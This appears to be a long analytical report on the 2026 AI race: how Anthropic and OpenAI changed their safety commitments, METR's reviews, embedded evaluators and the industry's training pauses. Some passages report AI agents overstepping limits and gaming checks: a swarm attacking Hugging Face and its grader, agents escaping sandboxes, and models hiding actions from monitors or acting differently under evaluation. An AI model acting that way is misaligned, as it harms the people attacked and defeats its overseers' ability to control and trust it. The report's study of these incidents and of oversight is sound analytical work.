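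Extra time may also help more at some stages than at others. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception, and he compares working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

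He has a point that a year's pause in 2023 would have delayed today's models by a year without giving researchers any longer to study them. But it would have given governments another year to prepare, and he accepts that society needs time for public debate. Anthropic benefited from not slowing down in those years, so he is not a neutral judge of whether it should have.

If he is right about the present, racing is becoming more harmful, because researchers who once had little to learn from existing models can now learn more from them. A company that hurries past a model now may lose the best chance anyone will have to learn from it before the next one is too dangerous.

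### Safety promises that depend on competitors

Companies rarely admit to cutting safety work to keep up with a rival, so it is hard to measure how often this happens. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their safety policies to take account of what their competitors do.

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

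Competition was part of Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The article also quotes Anthropic's policy, which warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

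That may well be right about a long pause by one company. But a promise to pause is most useful when competitors are moving fast, because that is when a company will be most tempted to carry on. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about the new version, objects that the old policy was clearly unconditional. The commenter argues that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others made equivalent commitments, it could have written that.

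The change is evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, even at a company that wants to be known for safety. It is not evidence that Anthropic's models became less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews, and a company can pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did in September. But without a promise, outsiders have less reason to expect a pause when they need one. If the race to the top leads rivals to copy Anthropic's good practices, they may also find it easier to drop their own promises once Anthropic has dropped one.

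OpenAI had already made some of its protections conditional on what other developers do. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how it prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post announcing this version, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon afterwards.

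OpenAI says it would use the clause only after confirming that the risks had really changed and judging that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions should prevent the worst kind of race to the bottom, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as a ratchet, with each team cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, while under pressure from a competitor.

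The reasoning behind the clause is sounder for some dangers than for others. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack, criminals can use that one, so OpenAI protects people less by making its own model refuse. But if a rival has built an AGI that might escape control, OpenAI would still need its own precautions, because a second uncontrolled AGI would be a new danger.

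## Whether developers can be trusted to build safe systems

Outsiders depend on developers' own judgement for most questions about AI safety, as they do with OpenAI's clause about rivals. AI companies have supplied most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* points out. The Trump administration has also encouraged the companies to police themselves.

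Anyone who wants a particular developer to build AGI first is trusting that developer to control the AGI, to be honest about its work, and to use the AGI for everyone's benefit if it can be controlled. A developer may deserve one kind of trust and not another. Honest and well-meaning researchers could lose control of their AI, while a competent company could keep control of an AGI and use it to dominate everybody else.

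### Control over today's systems

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei describes the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack into the grader, the system that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

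The attack on the grader points to a problem with how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, so a model can learn to pursue the score instead of the task. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has studied this with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises a finding that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions and over what OpenAI's own leaders say they want. Company leaders' good intentions don't solve this problem, because training may not pass them on to the model.

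Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. This is a guess about the future from the head of a rival company. He also writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic. That admission is more persuasive than his criticism of OpenAI. He says every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

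California went further and sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he blamed OpenAI's culture for putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and we can't judge from the count alone how serious the other 79 incidents were. Still, the article also describes a wave of admissions after the attack, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website, so the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated incident.

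There is also some reassuring evidence. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models was low. A company's rating of its own models deserves some suspicion, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, checked the part of the report about AI systems doing AI research, with access to a private version and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

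METR's agreement means more because it had rejected Anthropic's reasoning a few months before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. By October, METR believed this was happening at Anthropic.

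Even an accurate low risk rating for today's models is weak evidence that a company could control an AGI. A model can be safe because its developer has aligned it well or because it is too weak to do much harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were badly misaligned and still did little damage. If Anthropic's July models were safe only because they were weak, the rating would not apply to more powerful systems. The argument for Anthropic building AGI first depends on its models being safe because they are aligned, and METR's agreement that the risk was low does not establish that.

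Tests can also miss dangers that are already present. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies often use a model internally long before the public can. During that time, a misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training. Whether anyone would notice depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo's work with OpenAI has also shown that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated, so a good result may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

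### What companies say and what they do

Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Kim notes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he left Anthropic before his stock options vested.

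Giving up the options is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but not that he was right. Carlsmith had many of the same fears a year earlier, and he joined Anthropic. Both think the technology could be disastrous, but they disagree about whether working on it helps. Coxon's charge contradicts Amodei's claim that Anthropic is not racing. Outsiders can't settle that dispute by examining motives, but they can try to find out how fast the company is moving.

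METR did this in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key members of staff. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its findings at length. The main steps were these:

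1. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number, to track how capable the company's models were.
2. It compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth before then. Growth was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one.
3. It looked for the cause, and was confident that the company had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It thought that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI to do AI research.
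4. Taking everything into account, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff reported far more dramatic gains in informal polls, estimating on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

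The growth rate covers the year from October 2025, most of which had passed when Amodei called on the industry to slow down on 12 September. He gave this acceleration as his first reason for the call, so the figures support his description of the problem, but they don't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training another internal model in September or October, which is one sign that it did not stop.

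The wording of Anthropic's August risk report raises a more specific doubt about the company's candour. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it seemed plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's article).

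Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so its public statement was probably sincere. But the public version gave readers the company's best guess and left out its doubt, which was what mattered for safety. Anthropic did let METR read both versions and publish the criticism, which a company determined to mislead people would have been unlikely to do.

People who study only released models also get an incomplete picture. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

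METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR had to leave out much of its argument. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could be "a roadmap for others to go faster".

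A company that wanted to slow the field down and a company protecting its lead would both have a reason to hide that information, so we can infer little from the redactions about which kind of company Anthropic is. One way around this is to show the evidence to someone who will not publish it. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the full report.

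Anthropic will also have to apply its own rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against the policy and new steps to strengthen its safety and security. If Cotra is right, the company's next actions will be better evidence of its consistency than anything in Amodei's essays.

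### What a winner would do with AGI

If a company builds an AGI that it can control, its leaders could use it to cure diseases and share the wealth it creates, or to enrich themselves and become impossible to remove. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise is important, but it doesn't cover what the company would do with an AGI after building one.

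The company has had public shareholders to please since November 2026, when it listed its shares in what KSL's article had described as possibly the biggest public offering ever. Investors who buy shares in a fast-growing company expect it to keep growing, and a long pause for safety would cost them, and employees who own shares, a lot of money. Amodei himself warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

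Anthropic has some protection against this because it is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. Its directors can therefore put safety ahead of profit, although nothing guarantees that they will. A listing may also help outsiders, since listed companies must tell investors about serious risks and can be sued for misleading them. It is too early to know whether the listing has changed any safety decisions. But the incentives have clearly changed, and anyone who trusted Anthropic because of its record as a private company has a reason to check again.

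Power could tempt developers more than money. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems doing the same jobs might not refuse if their developer had trained them to obey its orders. A small group in charge of an AGI could then do what now takes thousands of willing people. OpenAI's founders had this kind of danger in mind when they worried about an AGI dictatorship.

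Better alignment would not remove the danger that a developer's leaders could use its AI to seize power. Even if the developer trained the AI to refuse to help anyone do this, including those leaders, they could order their staff to retrain it. Outsiders would therefore need to know who can change the AI's training and whether anyone has done so.

Secrecy about new models would make abuse harder to notice. METR learned of three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and had not released. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have more powerful models internally than they offer the public, and run them with vastly more computing power than outsiders can afford. This isn't sinister in itself, since a careful company should test a model for months before releasing it and may decide that it is too dangerous to release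 at all. But keeping a model from criminals also keeps it from everyone who might need to defend themselves against the company. If progress is twice as fast as before, holding a model back for three months gives insiders as large an advantage as holding it back for six months used to.

The moral argument for being first depends on the people in charge being trustworthy when AGI arrives, and they may not be the same people as today. They would also have to stay trustworthy with far more power than they have now. A government that took over their project would have to meet the same standard. None of this shows that anyone at an AI company is planning to seize power.

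### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders would have to take less on trust if they could check what developers do. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment during and after training. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

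Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced the company's first arrangement, which gives six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the design of the models. Anthropic fears that the design could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so.

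Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are better than those for the acceleration report, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. McCandlish says that project was separate and began well before the embedded evaluations, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

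Other evaluators have fewer rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

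METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to test its models, and is talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups. ITPro's article describes what each will do:

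- Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them. It will see selected models, including some unreleased ones, along with training data and records of suspicious behaviour.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment.
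- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish its discoveries.

OpenAI gives each evaluator group only the access it thinks that group's work needs. Apollo has a team of six at the company for four months and has the right to explain publicly the limits OpenAI placed on its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of groups but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the scheme as part of its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence, which several AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to something better and calls OpenAI's later release of data on its models' perplexity an excellent sign.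 But for now, Anthropic has kept its promise on evaluators more fully than OpenAI has.

Both schemes could miss a developer that uses its models to take power. Most of the work at OpenAI is about whether models do what their developers intend, and Apollo in particular looks for models that act against those intentions. A model that helped its developer take power would pass such a test. METR's wider role at Anthropic includes checking whether the company keeps its commitments, but that helps only if the company has made a verifiable commitment about power.

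Evaluators also cannot stop a developer from taking risks. METR can report that Anthropic is taking an unacceptable risk, but it has no authority to halt a training run or block a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal powers. Anthropic concedes that the comparison with banks is imperfect.

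Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant from doing an audit. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the group takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. It could not do much of its work if they stopped. Since the companies choose their evaluators, a group that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending them.

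METR's record partly answers this. It found Anthropic's February argument inadequate, criticised the August report for understating the acceleration, and told readers how much of its own evidence the company had removed. These findings show that METR is willing to offend its host. But none of them threatened to stop Anthropic from releasing a model or to harm its share listing, so METR's independence hasn't been tested when the stakes for Anthropic are highest.

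The terms may also depend on how much pressure the companies feel. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. A company that makes concessions voluntarily could reverse them later, such as if it fell behind its competitors.

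Embedded evaluators are still an improvement, because they make it harder for a company to hide an incident or exaggerate its precautions, and they could verify whether it had slowed down as promised. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may also become better at comparing them than almost any other outsider. But evaluators' reports can make a developer safe only if the company, its customers or a government acts on them.

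### How much safer a developer has to be

If somebody else would build AGI anyway, a developer that isn't perfectly trustworthy could still be justified in racing, but only if it is safer than the likely alternative by enough to outweigh the harm from racing.

The earlier comparison of probabilities becomes simpler if racing lowers the chance of a good outcome by the same amount whoever wins. Racing is then worthwhile only when

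(extra chance of being first) × (our advantage over the rival) > loss of safety from racing

"Our advantage" is how much more likely our victory is to turn out well than the rival's would be if nobody raced. The table assumes that racing raises our chance of being first by 20 percentage points. The numbers are invented.

| Good outcome if we win | Good outcome if the rival wins | Our advantage | Most safety that racing can cost |
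|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 4 points |
| 60% | 10% | 50 points | 10 points |

Even an advantage of 50 points, over a truly reckless or tyrannical rival, justifies a loss of only 10.

Outsiders should also reduce their estimate of a developer's advantage to account for their own uncertainty. If they think the developer is equally likely to be 20 points better than its rival or no better, its expected advantage is 10 points, and racing is justified only if it does no more than 2 points of harm. A developer that conceals evidence increases this uncertainty, even if it has a good reason to do so.

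A good outcome requires good motives as well as control. For example, a developer might have an 80 per cent chance of controlling its AGI and, if it does, a 70 per cent chance of using it for everyone's benefit. If it won the race, the chance of a good outcome would be 56 per cent. A rival with a 70 per cent chance of control and an 85 per cent chance of then using AGI well would do better, at about 60 per cent. People should therefore not always hope that the developer with the best safety research wins.

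On present evidence, Anthropic has a better claim to trust than OpenAI in two respects. Its known incidents were less severe, at least by Amodei's account, and it has given outsiders wider access. Both companies have disclosed more about their safety work than most of the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic counted. But openness today is only a rough guide to how an AGI would behave or what its owners would do with it. Nobody has shown whether Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI is 5 points or 50. If it is 5, racing would be a mistake even if it reduced safety by only 2 points.

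## Whether rivals would race anyway, and whether all could slow down

A developer that is somewhat safer than its rival still has no reason to race if the rival isn't racing, or if both would slow down together. Supporters of racing usually assume that neither is possible. These are predictions about particular governments and companies, and events in 2026 give some evidence about them.

### Whether China is racing

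Rendall and colleagues see little sign in the Chinese government's public statements and actions that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Nor do they see the level of secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare to earlier groups that had inside information about a foreign threat, stood to gain from a competitive policy and overstated the danger.

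A lobbyist's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Some evidence supports this one. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. DeepSeek says openly that it wants to build AGI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A government planning a secret project would be unlikely to announce it, although the data centres would be hard to hide.

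The evidence best fits the view that Chinese companies are chasing the frontier but their government has not yet committed to a race for superintelligence. If so, an American slowdown would let Chinese companies catch up, but it would not give control of the future to a government already determined to take it. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and now allows Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was racing for control of the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy them.

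With the payoffs in the earlier stag hunt, a country should hold back if it is more than one-third confident that its rival will too, so even modest doubt that China is racing matters. Wrongly holding back is also easier to correct than wrongly racing. If the United States holds back while China races, it loses some of its lead but can speed up again if it notices in time. If it races when China is not racing, it may cause China to start. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

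### The race against a German bomb

Some Americans want a Manhattan Project for AGI. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. Their fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission and the country still had some of the world's best physicists. But Germany never came close to building a bomb, and by the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence of this.

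One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the project. Nearly all of his colleagues kept working on it, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which was not close to building its own.

The example shows that a race can continue after the original reason for it has gone, but not that starting the project was a mistake, since nobody in 1942 could have known what the Allies learned two years later. A government that started an AGI project because it feared China would need somebody to keep checking whether the fear was justified, with enough authority to stop the project if it wasn't.

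### Proposals for a slower pace

There is no doubt that American AI companies are competing with one another. In 2026, though, some of the people doing the competing began to ask for a slower pace. Employees of frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, although they might find it difficult to agree. Amodei published his own plan the next day. It has three steps:

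1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, so that they can verify what it does.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are complying.

Amodei wrote that the steps did not have to happen strictly in this order and that some might be much harder than others. The evaluators would confirm that companies had taken enough time to align and safeguard their models.

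By November he wanted laws. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describe the five principles he proposed for American legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and they report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed private bodies test the models, and a regulator can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
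3. Evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops ever more capable AI.
5. Further measures control the pace of frontier development.

The first two principles would cover models the public has never seen. They would also let a regulator stop a company, which embedded evaluators cannot do. Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

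Altman and Brockman replied within hours. The second part of their proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models passed a new capability threshold. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies keep building better models without putting the most careful companies at a disadvantage.

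A law could include both Amodei's speed limit and OpenAI's capability limit, which would restrain different things. A company could obey a speed limit and still reach a dangerous level of capability, only later. Under a capability limit alone, it could race to the threshold and then race again as soon as it had permission to pass it.

A capability limit also needs a measure that every company can use. OpenAI prefers perplexity, along with other tests. To calculate it, a tester takes a piece of real text and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each word before seeing it. For n words,

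perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that these numbers are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models differ in how they split text into pieces, which may be shorter than words. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4, even though both models gave the whole word the same probability.

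Companies could solve that problem by agreeing on a standard unit and a standard text. Pachocki also concedes a more serious problem, which is that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its system much more capable. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but the figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The company also does not say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

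### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic did more than make proposals. The table shows what each of them stopped in 2026.

| | When | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra had critical cyber capabilities |
| OpenAI | About 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained unauthorised internet access |
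| Anthropic | November to January, at least six weeks | Pretraining of its next frontier model | A higher standard of security and alignment |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the reasons for the first pause on 18 August. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI later said it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

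The September pause covered more but was shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted its networks and improved its monitoring before it resumed training.

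This is good evidence that even 11 days can make a system safer, at least when the problem is in the software around a model. Finding out why a model tries to escape takes longer. The repairs may also have been incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it relies on, but the two groups had not verified this.

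Anthropic's delay is longer and affects an earlier stage of development. Amodei says no incident prompted it. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research is continuing, and that Amodei expects this to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it. It also reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. A company that only wanted to appear cautious could have announced the delay without reassigning so many people. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after listing its shares, so having public shareholders did not prevent it.

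### Whether pausing cost them their place

OpenAI's August pause did not have the effect that advocates of racing expect, in which a company that pauses falls behind, loses its influence and leaves the field to less careful developers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and about a week later Siddiqui reported that so many people were using it that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI has not said how much its September pause hurt its competitive position. Nobody can judge the effect of Anthropic's delay until its next model appears.

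Even if one of them had lost first place, it would be hard to tell whether the pause was the cause. The lead in AI has changed hands about every seven weeks. If these changes came at random, the leader would have about a 20 per cent chance of losing its place in any 11 days and nearly a 60 per cent chance in any six weeks, whether or not it paused. The industry has had only three pauses, too few to separate their effect from ordinary turnover.

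How much a delay matters also depends on which rival a company is worried about. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest competitor, but only between an eighth and a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese models. So a pause is much easier to defend against the objection about China than against the objection that another American company will take the lead. American law could address the objection about American competitors, because the same rules would apply to every company in the country.

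There is no sign, however, that OpenAI or Anthropic slowed down because the other had. Anthropic finished training another internal model around the time of OpenAI's pause, though it may have been completing an earlier run. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI complained of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. The pauses therefore show that a leading company can stop briefly without disaster, but not that it could do so alone for a year, or that its competitors will stop too.

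### What stands in the way

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, since cartels do this to raise prices. Any company may pause alone, but two companies that agreed to delay their next models could be breaking the law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

That makes President Trump's refusal to slow down particularly important. He insists that America is ahead of China and everyone else and will stay ahead. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Companies that want to slow down together need the government to make their agreement legal, so his opposition is an obstacle to voluntary restraint as well as to regulation.

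An agreement with China is also difficult because it could require China to accept a slower race while America kept both its lead and its advantage in chips. Amodei, for example, wants the United States to seek cooperation on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China might still agree if it feared losing control of AI more than it minded being second, because it would share in any disaster. But the country in second place gains less from a slowdown than the one in first, so China may expect something in return. America could offer some of the benefits of AI. It could also offer easier access to chips, but supporters of a democratic lead would strongly oppose that.

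Each side would also have to verify the other's compliance. Suppose an agreement halves the speed of AI progress and one country secretly carries on at full speed. It gains half a month's progress on the other for every month it goes undetected. If inspectors catch it after four months, it has gained two months, which is less than America's current lead over China. But if AI has made research ten times faster, the same four months gain it 20 months of progress at the earlier pace. Inspections that are fast enough today could therefore be far too slow after an intelligence explosion begins, which is a reason to negotiate early.

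OpenAI's September pause shows how little outsiders can see, even in a company that publishes a good deal. It resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so a competitor that relied on its public statements would have learned three weeks late that training had resumed. Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay for American companies, but China would probably not accept American evaluators in its laboratories unless America accepted Chinese ones.

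The number of developers is also a problem. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most such projects have far less computing power than the leading companies, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the immediate danger. It would become less effective over time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement on chips and data centres might therefore gain years for safety research, but it could not prevent superintelligence forever.

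### The accord and the dialogue

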